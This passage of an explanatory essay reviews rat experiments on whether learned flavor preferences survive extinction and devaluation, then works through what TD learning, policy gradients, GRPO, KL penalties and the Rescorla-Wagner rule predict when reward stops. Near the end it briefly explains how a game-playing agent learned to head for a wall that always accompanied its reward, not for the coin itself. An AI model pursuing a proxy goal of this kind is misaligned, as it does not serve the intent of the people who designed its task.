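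One possible explanation is that the rat remembers a mixture of almond and sugar as a single taste. During extinction, it forms a second memory, of almond in plain water. Plain almond then matches the second memory better than the first, however much time has passed. When the experimenters switch the nutrients instead, both memories are of mixtures, so neither matches plain almond exactly and the older one can still determine what the rat prefers. This explanation would also fit an experiment in which Higgins and Rescorla extinguished a preference. Mixing the flavor with the nutrient again did not restore it, but training with the nutrient after the flavor did.

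The evidence on recovery is mixed. Díaz and De la Casa trained rats with sour citric acid and saccharin. The rats' preference for the acid over water disappeared during repeated tests but returned after three weeks. Delamater's group suggests that the rats had temporarily become used to the sour taste. Untrained rats, which normally preferred water, also became indifferent over the repeated tests and preferred water again after three weeks.

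### Hunger and thirst

The rats that kept their preference through 20 tests were thirsty. Harris and colleagues also trained thirsty rats and then tested them hungry, and these rats' preference for almond over water declined. They proposed that a rat that drinks almond with sugar forms two associations with the almond, one with the sugar's taste and one with its calories, and that whether the rat is hungry or thirsty during the test determines which association guides its choice. If only the association with calories extinguishes, the preference should last in thirsty rats and fade in hungry ones.

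Another of their experiments, described by García Burgos, complicates this explanation. After training the rats, they made the sugar unattractive. This also made almond less attractive to rats that had gone straight from training to this step, but not to rats that had drunk almond without sugar in between. Drinking almond alone had apparently weakened its association with the taste of sugar, even though it had not reduced the preference for almond over water in the earlier tests. Perhaps the preference no longer depended on that association, or perhaps enough of the association remained for the rats to prefer almond to water.

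In hungry rats, the preference can fade within days. García-Burgos and González Reyes (2011), in *Predictive learning in nutrient-based flavor conditioning*, gave eight thirsty rats almond mixed with a strong sugar solution in four short sessions. Eight other rats drank the almond first and the sugar immediately afterwards, which produced no preference, so they served as controls. The experimenters then restricted the rats' food and offered them almond and water once a day for six days. On the first two days, the first group clearly preferred almond and drank a larger share of it than the controls did. From the fourth day, the two groups no longer differed reliably.

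The missing sugar may not be the only cause of such a decline. In two experiments in *Sucrose-based flavor preferences in rats*, hungry rats lost some of their preference after drinking the flavor alone, but so did control rats that had drunk only water. In two further experiments, the experimenters offered two bottles of the flavor in each extinction session to make it resemble the two-bottle test that followed. The rats that drank the flavor then lost more of their preference than the controls. Drinking the flavor without sugar can therefore reduce the preference in hungry rats, but the effect seems to depend on how closely the extinction sessions resemble the test. García-Burgos and González Reyes tested all their rats repeatedly with almond, so they could not separate the effect of drinking it from the effect of time.

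García Burgos offers a different explanation for the decline. He suggests that a hungry rat remembers what it learned about the flavor and the sugar but also learns that the flavor alone brings no nutrients. The flavor would then signal that no food is coming. If so, a rat should drink less of another flavor it likes when the experimenter mixes the two, and it should be slow to relearn the original preference.

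Elizalde's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that hunger makes these preferences fade. Her pump had delivered the starch straight to the rats' stomachs, so the preference should have depended on nutrients. Yet on days when she restricted their food, the rats still took more than 90% of their fluid from the flavor that had been paired with starch. García Burgos points to an experiment that may help explain this. Drucker and colleagues found that such preferences no longer resisted extinction when food-restricted rats chose between the flavor and water, whereas Elizalde's rats chose between two flavors, only one of which had come with starch.

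### What else is on offer

A rat that chooses the paired flavor over the unpaired one might be avoiding the unpaired flavor without particularly liking the paired one. García-Burgos and González Reyes raise this objection to many demonstrations of persistence. Rats can learn this avoidance during training, because the unpaired flavor appears only when the reward is absent. Extinction would not undo it, because the unpaired flavor still comes without the reward. The rat would then keep choosing the paired flavor even if that flavor had lost all its learned appeal.

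Avoidance of the unpaired flavor can't fully explain the preference Elizalde's rats showed before extinction, because they took 97% of their fluid from the starch-paired flavor when the alternative was plain water. But her long extinction tests offered the paired and unpaired flavors together, so avoidance might account for some of the persistence. This objection is weaker for the experiments in which thirsty rats repeatedly chose between almond and water, because those rats had no unpaired flavor to avoid. It doesn't apply to the 2021 experiments, because both flavors had come with a nutrient.

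Researchers have not always found extinction in thirsty rats, even with Delamater's comparison. In *The Extinction Procedure Modifies a Conditioned Flavor Preference in Non-Hungry Rats*, González Reyes, Morillas Gonzalez and Hall (2016) found that rats trained both hungry and thirsty preferred a flavor that had not been extinguished to one that had. Rats that were only thirsty showed no reliable preference unless, after extinction, they drank sucrose again and separately received a drug that made them sick. The researchers therefore doubted that extinction alone had weakened the association between the flavor and the sugar.

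Delamater's group replied that the 2016 experiments may have missed a small effect. Most of them used a single 15-minute choice test, while the 2021 experiments used at least two 30-minute tests and switched the bottles' positions. The thirsty rats in 2016 leaned toward the flavor that had not been extinguished, though not reliably. The experiment that found a clear preference after renewed exposure to sucrose also used two tests, so the extra test might have revealed a loss that was already there. This explanation is plausible, and three experiments have found the loss without renewed exposure. But the two laboratories also used different strains of rat and different amounts of extinction, so why their results differ remains uncertain.

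The same extinction procedure can seem to work or fail depending on which drinks the experimenter offers afterwards. Boakes and colleagues trained rats with almond and sucrose together, then let them drink one or the other on its own. Drinking almond alone reduced the rats' preference for sweetened almond over plain sugar water, but not their preference for almond over water. Drinking sucrose alone had the opposite effects.

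Boakes and colleagues suggest that a rat judges each drink against a standard set by what it has recently been drinking. A rat used to plain sucrose might find unsweetened almond less appealing, even if it has forgotten nothing about the almond. If this is right, some changes in choice come from a shift in that standard and reveal little about what the rat has learned. It is therefore risky to conclude from a single kind of test, including Delamater's, that an association has been lost.

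### Extinction of likes and dislikes in people

Psychologists call similar learning in people evaluative conditioning, a change in how much someone likes a thing after it has appeared with something they already like or dislike. *Flavor evaluative conditioning and contingency awareness* notes that surprisingly few of these studies have used flavors. It describes the first that did, by Zellner and colleagues in 1983. Participants drank flavored teas, one of which always contained sugar, and later preferred the flavor of that tea even without the sugar. The experiment does not show whether this preference would have lasted through weeks of drinking the tea unsweetened.

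Most of the evidence on extinction in people comes from experiments with pictures. In *Once in Contact, Always in Contact* (1988), Baeyens and colleagues paired neutral pictures with liked or disliked ones, then showed the formerly neutral pictures alone. The participants' new likes and dislikes persisted. In later work, Baeyens and colleagues proposed that a picture can remind someone of the thing it appeared with without making them expect that thing. If so, showing the picture alone contradicts no expectation, and the person has no reason to change how much they like it.

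A larger body of evidence suggests that such likes can weaken. *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans* (Hofmann et al., 2010) combined the results of more than 200 studies. On average, the pairings shifted people's evaluations by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. The effect was smaller after extinction than immediately after the pairings.

Gawronski, Gast and De Houwer looked for the reason in *Is Evaluative Conditioning Really Resistant to Extinction?* (2015). In their experiments, showing the pictures alone weakened the effect on participants' ratings, but only if participants had also rated the pictures straight after the pairings. The researchers also measured liking indirectly, by timing how quickly people judged positive and negative words after seeing each picture. Extinction had no detectable effect on this measure, whether or not participants had given an earlier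 rating. They concluded that extinction had changed how people arrived at their ratings but not their underlying evaluations. Such measures tend to be noisy, though, so they could miss a partial loss, just as a choice between almond and water can.

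## Is the flavor liked for itself or as a sign of the food?

The thirsty rats that kept choosing almond through 20 tests without sugar may have come to value almond for itself, or almond may have kept reminding them of sugar. We couldn't tell which from a fading preference either, since animals can tire of things they enjoy for their own sake. Devaluation is more informative because it makes the sugar less valuable to the rats without changing the almond flavor.

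### Spoiling one food and not the other

In a typical devaluation experiment, a rat sometimes drinks almond mixed with sucrose and sometimes banana mixed with Polycose, the starch product. The experimenter then gives it plain sucrose followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick. On other days it drinks plain Polycose and stays well. After a few rounds the rat avoids sucrose but still drinks Polycose. Finally it chooses between almond and banana in plain water. Neither flavor has ever come before sickness, so if the rat avoids almond, it must have connected almond with sucrose in particular.

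The second nutrient is a control. A rat that has recently been sick might drink less of everything, or avoid anything that once tasted sweet. Either would reduce its drinking of both flavors, whereas a specific memory of sucrose should affect only how much almond it drinks.

Dwyer used this method in *Reinforcer devaluation in palatability-based learned flavor preferences* (2005). He mixed one flavor with 2% sucrose and another with 2% maltodextrin, kept the training brief, and let the rats eat and drink freely, so the calories should have mattered little. The rats came to prefer both flavors to a third that had never accompanied a pleasant taste. He then devalued one of the carbohydrates, by pairing it with sickness in one experiment and by letting the rats drink their fill of it in the other. Both methods reduced the preference for the flavor that had been mixed with that carbohydrate,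 but not for the other. Delamater, Sclafani and others also concluded in 2006 that rats connect a flavor with the particular taste of its nutrient.

These results rule out the simplest version of intrinsic value, in which training makes the rat like almond and the memory of sugar no longer matters. But they don't show that the rat expects sugar when it tastes almond. A person may enjoy a song because it reminds them of a friend, and stop enjoying it after a quarrel, without ever expecting the friend to appear when it plays. Almond could work the same way, especially if the rat has always tasted it together with sugar rather than before it. The rat would then like almond without predicting sugar, but almond's value wouldn't be fully intrinsic because it would still depend on the value of sugar.

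### A choice that extinction reverses

In 2007 Delamater combined devaluation with extinction. His rats first drank four flavors, two mixed with sucrose (say, almond and banana) and two with Polycose (vanilla and strawberry). They then drank almond and vanilla repeatedly without any nutrient. Next he gave the rats both nutrients but paired only one with sickness. In the final tests, each rat chose between the two flavors that had been mixed with the same nutrient.

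The rats preferred the flavor that had not gone through extinction while the nutrient was still good, but switched to the extinguished flavor after the nutrient had become sickening.

A simple calculation, not taken from Delamater, shows why this happens. Suppose that a flavor's appeal is *a* + *s* × *v*, where *a* is the flavor's own value, *s* is the strength of its link to the nutrient, and *v* is the nutrient's current value to the rat. Let *s* be 1 for banana and let extinction reduce it to 0.5 for almond. When sucrose is worth 6, banana's appeal is *a* + 6 and almond's is *a* + 3, so the rat prefers banana. If sickness lowers sucrose's value to −6, banana's appeal is *a* − 6 and almond's is *a* − 3, so the rat prefers almond. Because extinction weakened almond's link to sucrose, almond gained less appeal when sucrose was valuable and lost less when sucrose became aversive.

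Both flavors had the same training, so *a* is presumably the same for both and drops out of the comparison. Almond and banana might each have acquired a great deal of value of their own without changing the rats' choice. Delamater's result is good evidence that *s* exists and that extinction affects it, but it doesn't show how large *a* is.

Estimating *a* requires comparing the flavor with something untrained, such as water. Harris and colleagues came close to this when they found that spoiling the sugar no longer made almond less attractive to rats that had gone through extinction. By then, something other than the link to sugar's taste seemed to be supporting the preference. The researchers suggested that training had permanently changed how pleasant almond tasted to the rats.

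### Weakened or hidden?

Extinction could have damaged the link between almond and sucrose, or only kept it from influencing the choice. The 2007 results fit either possibility. When Delamater's laboratory switched which nutrient came with each flavor instead of removing the nutrients, the original links survived. Rats that went straight on to devaluation avoided the flavor most recently paired with the devalued nutrient, while rats that waited three weeks before devaluation avoided the flavor first paired with it. Extinction may do more damage than switching, since the preferences extinguished in the 2021 experiments did not recover over a similar wait.

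Surprisingly, the older pairing again determined the rats' preference. If they had simply remembered both pairings, each flavor would have reminded them of both nutrients and they should have been indifferent. The researchers suggest that the original learning may have interfered with the later learning and weakened it, or that later learning depends more on its circumstances, including how recent it is.

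The evidence is stronger for Polycose than for sucrose. In the first six choice tests, only the rats with spoiled Polycose showed the pattern. Those with spoiled sucrose showed it in six further tests, after every rat had chosen between the two nutrients themselves. The rats had received sucrose in a previous experiment, which may have made it harder for them to connect sucrose with a new flavor.

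Devaluation by sickness has a more basic problem. When the rat drinks plain sucrose and then falls ill, the sucrose may remind it of almond, so that it associates the illness directly with almond. It would later avoid almond without thinking of sucrose. In the arithmetic above, the procedure would have lowered *a*, and the experimenter would mistake this for a change in *v*.

When a rat tastes almond and sucrose in the same mouthful during training, each can become a reminder of the other. If almond comes before sucrose instead, the link from almond to sucrose is presumably stronger than the link back, so sucrose should be less likely to bring almond to mind during the sickness sessions. Delamater's laboratory had used mixtures and accepted that both processes could have contributed.

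They proposed separating the two explanations by putting the three-week wait after the sickness instead of before it. If the rat has already linked the illness to almond, waiting should not change which flavor it avoids. If the rat instead recalls the nutrient when it chooses, the older pairing should take over during the wait, as it did before.

### Liking and wanting

Harris and colleagues' suggestion was about pleasure, but the amount a rat drinks is a poor measure of pleasure. Many researchers divide reward into "liking", the pleasure of consuming something, and "wanting", the motivation to get it. The two usually go together, but a person can crave a cigarette they won't much enjoy.

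An experiment on mice drinking milkshake produced an apparent case of this. In *Disentangling the role of NAc D1 and D2 cells in hedonic eating*, Guillaumin, Viskaitis and colleagues (2023) studied two kinds of neuron in the nucleus accumbens, named D1 and D2 cells after their dopamine receptors. When they activated the D2 cells with light as the mice licked, the mice started more bouts of licking and licked more in total. But the gaps between licks within a bout grew longer, which the researchers took as a sign that the mice were enjoying the milkshake less. They caution that these gaps may be an unreliable measure of pleasure once an animal is getting full.

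Rats drink in bursts of licks separated by short pauses. The usual measure of liking is lick cluster size, the average number of licks in a burst, which increases with the concentration of a pleasant solution and decreases with the concentration of an unpleasant one. A rat can drink less of a solution that it likes more. Dwyer (2008), in *Microstructural analysis of conditioned and unconditioned responses to maltodextrin*, found that rats drank most at middle concentrations, while their lick clusters kept growing as the solution got stronger.

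Researchers can also squirt a flavor into the rat's mouth and film its reaction. Rats stick out their tongues and move their mouths rhythmically when a taste is pleasant, and gape, rub their chins and flail their forelimbs when it is unpleasant.

### Does pleasure keep the preference going?

Dwyer and colleagues used lick clusters to test whether a lasting change in liking explains why flavor preferences resist extinction. Their rats drank one flavor in 16% sucrose and another in 2% sucrose. The researchers then offered both flavors in 2% sucrose over repeated test cycles, sometimes side by side and sometimes one at a time. The rats drank more of the flavor that had come with strong sucrose, and this difference did not shrink. Their lick clusters were also larger for that flavor, but only in the first cycle.

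The rats kept choosing the flavor after the sign of pleasure had disappeared, so something other than a lasting increase in the flavor's pleasantness must have sustained their choice, at least in the later tests.

That argument depends on lick clusters being sensitive enough to detect a small remaining difference, and Dwyer's later work gives some reason to doubt this. In *Licking microstructure and hedonic changes after flavour preference learning in rats*, Riordan and Dwyer (2019) trained 80 rats in four groups with one flavor in a 16% carbohydrate solution and another in a 2% solution. All four groups clearly preferred the flavor from the stronger solution. Lick clusters were slightly larger for that flavor overall, but when each group was considered separately, the difference was statistically reliable in only one.

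They then pooled these results with earlier ones from rats trained in the same way, including the first test from 2009. Training had lengthened lick clusters by about five licks on average, or roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. Experiments that filmed rats' faces, or that delivered the nutrient straight to the stomach, had mostly found changes of between half a standard deviation and slightly more than one. Learning does seem to make flavors more pleasant, but lick clusters may not detect this well when rats drink the flavor and the sugar together. Some of the pleasure could therefore have survived undetected in the 2009 experiment.

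Another possible problem is that a rat used to almond in strong sucrose may be disappointed by almond in weak sucrose. Riordan and Dwyer avoided this by measuring lick clusters with both flavors in the strong solution. Disappointment is a poor explanation for the 2009 result, though, because it should have been greatest in the first cycle of tests, when the larger lick clusters appeared.

Other evidence separates preference from pleasure. In Riordan and Dwyer's experiments, the group with the largest increase in lick clusters had the weakest preference when given a choice of bottles. Stomach infusions made rats prefer bitter and sour flavors without reliably changing their facial reactions. *Learned preference for a hedonically negative flavor is observed after pairings with* (2010) reports that animals came to prefer an unpleasant flavor when it was paired with rewarding effects in the gut,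 but not when it was paired with a pleasant flavor. The nutrients may have made the animals want the flavor more without improving its taste much.

Pleasure seems to play some part. When Breslin and colleagues put a mildly unpleasant flavor in rats' mouths and followed it with sucrose, the rats' facial reactions to the flavor became more positive. Pleasure may help establish some preferences that later continue without it.

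### A preference made in the brain

In all these experiments the flavor came with a food, so it could always have been a sign of that food. Guillaumin and colleagues replaced the food with a burst of brain activity. They first offered mice two flavors with identical nutritional content and noted which one each mouse liked less. Then, in daily sessions, licking the less-liked flavor switched on a light that activated the D1 cells in the nucleus accumbens. The mice drank the other flavor in separate sessions without the light.

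Over seven days the six mice drank more and more of the flavor that came with stimulation. When the researchers offered both flavors again with the stimulation light off, the mice spent more time on that flavor than they had at the start and less on the one they had originally preferred. Activating D2 cells in the same way had no such effect.

The first preference might have weakened anyway. Three control mice, which received the light but had no light-sensitive protein in their cells, began choosing more evenly, though they did not switch. With so few animals, the comparison is uncertain. In the final test, the difference between the groups fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057), even with a one-sided test, which is more lenient.

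The pattern of licking suggested that the mice both liked and wanted the flavor more. In the final test, licks lasted longer, the gaps between them were shorter, and the mice returned to the bottle more often. That test used two bottles, and Riordan and Dwyer avoid this kind of analysis in two-bottle tests because switching between bottles can change how an animal licks. But the mice showed similar signs of increased liking during training, when they had only one bottle.

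So the activity of one type of cell can apparently act as a reward signal, and the resulting preference at least sometimes persists when the stimulation is no longer given. The mice may have valued the flavor itself, or they may have licked in the hope of more stimulation. A test without the light can't distinguish these explanations, for the same reason that a test without sugar can't.

### When long training makes the food irrelevant

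Almost all the devaluation results above come from short training. González, Sánchez and de Brugada (2024), in *The nature of training in flavor preference learning determines the underlying associative structure*, compared short and long training in three experiments with sucrose. After either of two short schedules, rats that had just drunk their fill of sucrose showed less preference for the flavor that had been paired with it. After long training, rats that had drunk their fill kept the preference.

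González and de Brugada's experiment with sucrose and maltodextrin compared short and long training. The long-trained rats, which had six sessions with each mixture, again ignored the devaluation. Their data were about five times as likely if the flavors were equally attractive as if they were not. The short-trained rats turned away from only one flavor. General fullness can't explain this, because the two carbohydrates have the same calories and fullness should therefore have reduced the appeal of both flavors.

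However, general fullness might explain the long-trained rats' behavior. They drank about as much of the devalued flavor as the short-trained rats did but less of the other flavor, although the latter difference was not statistically reliable. Pre-feeding may have made both flavors less appealing to them. González and de Brugada answer that the long-trained rats in the 2024 experiments still preferred the sucrose flavor to an unpaired one after drinking sucrose, which they should not have done if all flavors had lost their appeal.

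The two papers explain the effect of long training differently. The 2024 paper proposes that, with enough experience, a flavor comes to directly trigger the pleasure that sugar used to produce, while the 2026 paper emphasizes automatic drinking. This difference matters for intrinsic value because a rat that enjoys almond without any memory of sugar likes almond for itself, whereas a rat that drinks almond automatically may not value it at all. Both rats would ignore the devaluation, so the 2026 experiment, which measured only how much the rats drank, can't distinguish between them. Measuring lick clusters or facial reactions might.

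It is also unclear how general the effect is. In Peter Holland's experiments with cues that preceded food, animals remained sensitive to devaluation however long they were trained, and González and de Brugada know of only a few exceptions, two of them in crickets. Their own long-trained rats had 36 hours with each mixture. Many flavor experiments use two to four sessions of 10 to 30 minutes, so even the short schedule in this study was long by comparison.

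Some of the most persistent preferences, though, came from training this long. Kimbrough and Houpt's rats, which still preferred their flavor 48 days later, had been exposed to it for 48 hours. Their preference might have been insensitive to the food's value from the start, and if so, its persistence would be little evidence of how well they remembered the nutrient. This is only a possibility, because González and de Brugada point out that the effect of such long training on extinction is still untested.

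### What the flavor is worth on its own

After short training, a good part of a flavor's appeal comes from its link with a particular food and changes when that food does. The remainder, the *a* in the arithmetic, is still an open question. It could be what keeps thirsty rats choosing almond after extinction has weakened the link with sugar, and what increases with long training. But a link to calories could also explain the thirsty rats' choices, and habit could explain those of the long-trained rats.

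If the remainder is a value of the flavor's own, it need not be pleasure. When a cue signals food, some animals are drawn to the cue itself, while others go to where the food arrives. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that after researchers paired rats' sucrose reward with sickness, the rats visited the sucrose site less but were still drawn to the cue. A cue can evidently still attract an animal after its reward has lost value. It is less clear whether the rats still *valued* the cue. They may have approached it out of habit, or relied on an estimate of its worth that they had not yet had occasion to correct.

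In the flavor experiments described here, the animals only had to lick a spout, as they had in training. A stricter experiment would train rats for a long time with almond and sugar, put them off the sugar, and confirm that they now refuse it. The rats would then get a new lever that delivered only unsweetened almond. Only a rat that values almond for itself should both learn to press the lever and keep pressing it. Recording the rat's lick clusters as it drank would help show whether it also enjoyed the almond.

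## What do the learning rules predict when reward stops?

Some learning rules store a forecast of reward. When the reward stops, the forecast becomes wrong and then falls. Other rules store only a tendency to act, which makes no prediction that could be wrong. Both kinds are simple enough that we can calculate what should happen to a rat, or a program, that keeps choosing almond after the sugar is gone.

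### A forecast that falls

Temporal-difference learning corrects the value function after every step. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, gives its simplest form. An agent in situation *s* receives a reward *r* and moves to situation *s′*. The prediction error, δ, is

δ = *r* + *V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

and the agent adds a fraction of that error to its old estimate:

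*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + αδ

Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1, almond has a value of 1, and almond now leads to nothing. On the first presentation the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, so the value drops to 0.9. On the second the error is −0.9 and the value drops to 0.81. Each presentation removes a tenth of the remaining value, so the value is 0.35 after 10 presentations and 0.05 after 28.

Cues that come earlier lose value more slowly. Suppose a tone precedes the almond and both start at 1. During the first few trials, the almond's forecast is still high, so the error at the tone is small. By the same arithmetic, the tone is worth 0.74 after 10 trials and 0.22 after 28.

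Under this rule, the value falls only when the agent meets the cue, so a rat that never tastes almond again keeps its old estimate. Kimbrough and Houpt's rats still had their preference after a 34-day break, but the rule predicts no loss during a break, so only the 14 days of testing before it count as evidence against the predicted decline. A mistaken estimate can persist for the same reason. If one bad experience pushes a cue's estimated value below that of the alternative, an agent that always takes the option with the higher estimate stops trying the cue and never corrects the mistake.

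An agent's choices also may not show how far the value has fallen. An agent that always takes the higher-valued option will still choose almond over water after 28 presentations, because 0.05 is more than zero. Many agents instead choose probabilistically, with odds that depend on the difference in value. If every 0.2 of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7, the agent picks almond 99% of the time at the start, 85% after 10 presentations and 56% after 28. So a rat that keeps choosing almond over water might have lost nearly all of its forecast. Delamater's method would detect the loss because it compares an extinguished flavor with an intact one, which after 10 presentations means comparing 0.35 with 1.

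### A tendency with nothing to correct

A policy gradient adjusts the policy directly. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out the version that developers use to train language models. Write π(*a*) for the probability of action *a* and θ for the numbers that determine the policy. After the agent takes action *a* and receives reward *r*, the update is

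θ ← θ + α(*r* − *b*)∇log π(*a*)

The last term, ∇log π(*a*), is the direction in which to change θ to make action *a* more likely. The baseline, *b*, is the reward the agent has come to expect. The action becomes more likely if the reward is above *b* and less likely if it is below.

When every reward equals the baseline, *r* − *b* is zero and nothing changes. A coding model that scores zero on every program, with a baseline of zero, will keep writing the programs it wrote before.

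Just after the reward stops, though, the baseline is out of date. Suppose a rat chooses almond 90% of the time and water 10%, with a baseline of 1 left over from training and a reward that is now zero. If the policy has a single parameter θ, the log odds of choosing almond, then ∇log π is 0.1 when the rat chooses almond and −0.9 when it chooses water. Choosing almond therefore moves θ by −0.1α, away from almond. Choosing water moves it by +0.9α, toward almond, because water earned less than the baseline. The rat chooses almond nine times as often, but each almond choice moves θ only one-ninth as far, so the average change is 0.9 × (−0.1α) + 0.1 × 0.9α = 0.

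This holds for any policy. The baseline contributes *b* times the average of ∇log π(*a*), and that average is the gradient of the sum of the action probabilities. The sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the only condition is that the baseline must not depend on the action the agent took. The learned policy therefore has no systematic tendency to fade when reward stops, although a value function trained on the same experience would fall toward zero.

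The individual updates still add noise. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found in *Beyond variance reduction* that baselines can change the course of learning even though they don't change the average update. With a low baseline, an agent quickly committed to whatever it had been doing, sometimes to the second-best of three options. With a high baseline, each action became less likely after the agent took it, and the policy stayed varied for longer. A baseline learned when rewards were higher is too high once they stop, so it might make the policy more varied, but in the almond example this effect is tiny. At a learning rate of 0.1, the average probability of choosing almond falls by about 0.003 of a percentage point per choice, and it stops falling once the baseline has adjusted to the new reward level.

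Many agents use an actor-critic design, which learns a value function and a policy together and replaces *r* − *b* with the prediction error δ. During extinction, choosing almond leads to a taste that still has some forecast value, while choosing water leads to a taste with none. The average update to θ is proportional to the difference between the two forecasts, so it favors almond until almond's forecast reaches zero. The policy therefore moves slightly further toward almond even as the agent expects sugar less and less, and nothing afterwards moves it back.

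Policy gradients can weaken a response after reward stops, as happens when animals stop pressing levers that no longer bring food. Pressing takes more effort than resting, and even a small penalty for effort makes the rewards unequal, so the average update favors resting. Drinking from either of two bottles of flavored water takes the same effort, so effort wouldn't shift the choice between them. This would fit Elizalde's finding that her rats drank less of the starch-paired flavor after the starch stopped but kept choosing it over the other one. The fit is loose, because a falling forecast of reward combined with a habit of taking the better option would produce the same result.

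### Comparing answers within a group

Developers often train language models without a stored baseline. In group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training compares them with each other. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives a formula that subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers earn the same reward, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and standard code sets the result to zero. *BV-Blend* (2026) describes a version with a small constant in the denominator, so the result is zero without a special rule.

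In this method the cancellation is exact. *ExTra* (2026) proves that a group with equal rewards contributes no reward gradient, whatever the reward is. The baseline can't be out of date because it comes from the current answers, so a model whose reward drops from 1 to 0 on every answer doesn't go through a noisy period. Methods that mix in baselines from earlier training, as *BV-Blend* proposes, lose some of this protection.

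*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a direct check. The researchers had a small mathematics model attempt each problem 512 times and collected 190 that it always solved or always failed. When they trained on these, the reward signal vanished, and a separate penalty for moving away from the original model dominated the updates.

Small errors in the training system's probabilities can make the average update less neutral. Developers usually generate answers with one program and update the model with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same answer. Developers correct for this by weighting each answer by the ratio of the two probabilities, and they often cap extreme ratios. Han and Hu show that with a cap, adding the same constant to every reward changes the average update. An outdated baseline could then push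 the policy steadily in one direction. Subtracting the group's average reward prevents this when all rewards are equal.

Rewards can also be meaningless while still varying. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained mathematics models with rewards decided by a coin flip. To a first approximation, the average effect is again zero, but there is a smaller effect that depends on how lopsided the policy already is. They calculate that with two options, a preference tends to weaken if it is stronger than about 82% and to strengthen if it is milder. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the policy became more varied during training. It became less varied when they added clipping, which limits how much a single update can raise or lower a probability.

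The choice of prompts may matter too. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, report that random rewards on a broad range of prompts made models more erratic and less capable, while random rewards on a narrow range could reinforce answers a model already favored. Clay and colleagues suggest that this reinforcement happens because frequent answers collect more accidental rewards. But in the simple update above, a rare answer gets a larger push when it occurs, which cancels that advantage. Their explanation therefore needs another factor, such as clipping or luck.

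### What pulls a policy back

Training procedures often include other terms besides reward, and these can make a preference fade when reward alone would not.

The most common is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that the best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by *e* raised to the power of reward divided by β, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If every answer earns the same reward, the rescaling cancels the multiplier, and the best policy is the reference model itself.

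For example, suppose an agent originally chose almond and water equally often, and almond then earned one more point than water. With β at about 0.46, the best policy chooses almond 90% of the time. Once the two options earn the same, the best policy is an even split, and continued training should bring the agent back to it. The penalty makes the preference fade whether or not the agent had ever valued almond for itself.

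How quickly a trained preference returns to the reference depends on β, which can be very small. The experiments on problem difficulty used 0.001. In the almond example, a penalty of that size pulls about 450 times more weakly than a one-point reward. But developers seldom apply gradients directly. Adam, a widely used method for turning gradients into updates, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a weak pull can still produce full-sized steps once it is the only one left. The test on 190 problems can't show how fast the return would be, since the model started at the reference. Chen and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their main experiments, so there was no such pull.

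An entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes that this is mathematically the same as using a reference policy that gives every action equal probability. Returning to an even split is reasonable for a rat with two bottles, but a language model would return to choosing every word at random. An entropy bonus acting without reward would therefore destroy the model's abilities along with its preferences.

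Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) separated this shrinking from Adam's gradient update. The resulting method, AdamW, multiplies each weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and a decay coefficient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical coefficient for language models. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which the smallest model in the difficulty experiments used, decay would take about 2.3 million steps to halve the weights, and those experiments ran for only 58 steps.

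Weight decay also pulls weights toward zero, not toward their values before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't selectively remove what the model learned from reward. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) shows that the direct contribution of any old update eventually decays under AdamW. The old data can still influence the final weights, because each early update changed the starting point for later ones.

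### Which feature gets the credit

So far the agent has had one cue. In training, several features usually accompany reward, and the learning rule has to divide the credit among them.

The standard account in psychology is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. In the form that Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, present, each cue has its own learning rate, which reflects how noticeable the cue is. After every trial, the value of each cue that was present changes by

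learning rate × (reward − sum of the values of all cues present)

The rule also has a learning rate for the reward, set to 1 here for simplicity. All the cues share one prediction error, so a cue gains value only while the cues together predict less reward than arrives.

The game-playing agent always found its coin at the right-hand end of the level. If the coin has a learning rate of 0.3, the right-hand wall a rate of 0.1, and the reward a value of 1, then after the first trial the coin is worth 0.3 and the wall 0.1. The remaining error is 0.6, so the second trial adds 0.18 to the coin and 0.06 to the wall, bringing them to 0.48 and 0.16. The coin gets three times as much of each correction as the wall, and the corrections stop when their combined value reaches 1, with the coin at 0.75 and the wall at 0.25.

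If the designers put the coin at the left-hand end, an agent that follows the higher value will go to the coin. If the wall had been the more noticeable feature and the rates had been reversed, the agent would have gone to the wall. It would have received the same rewards in either case.

The rule doesn't identify a true goal because nothing in the training data distinguishes one. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* explains that a close relative of the rule settles around values that minimize the squared prediction error. When the coin and the wall always appear together, any two values that add up to 1 reduce that error to zero, such as 0.75 and 0.25, 0 and 1, or 2 and −1. Which pair the agent learns depends on the learning rates and the starting values. A policy gradient has the same limitation, since a policy that heads for the coin and one that heads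 for the wall take the same steps in every training level. Adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere would resolve the ambiguity. The wall without the coin would bring no reward, so its value would fall to zero and the coin's would rise to 1.

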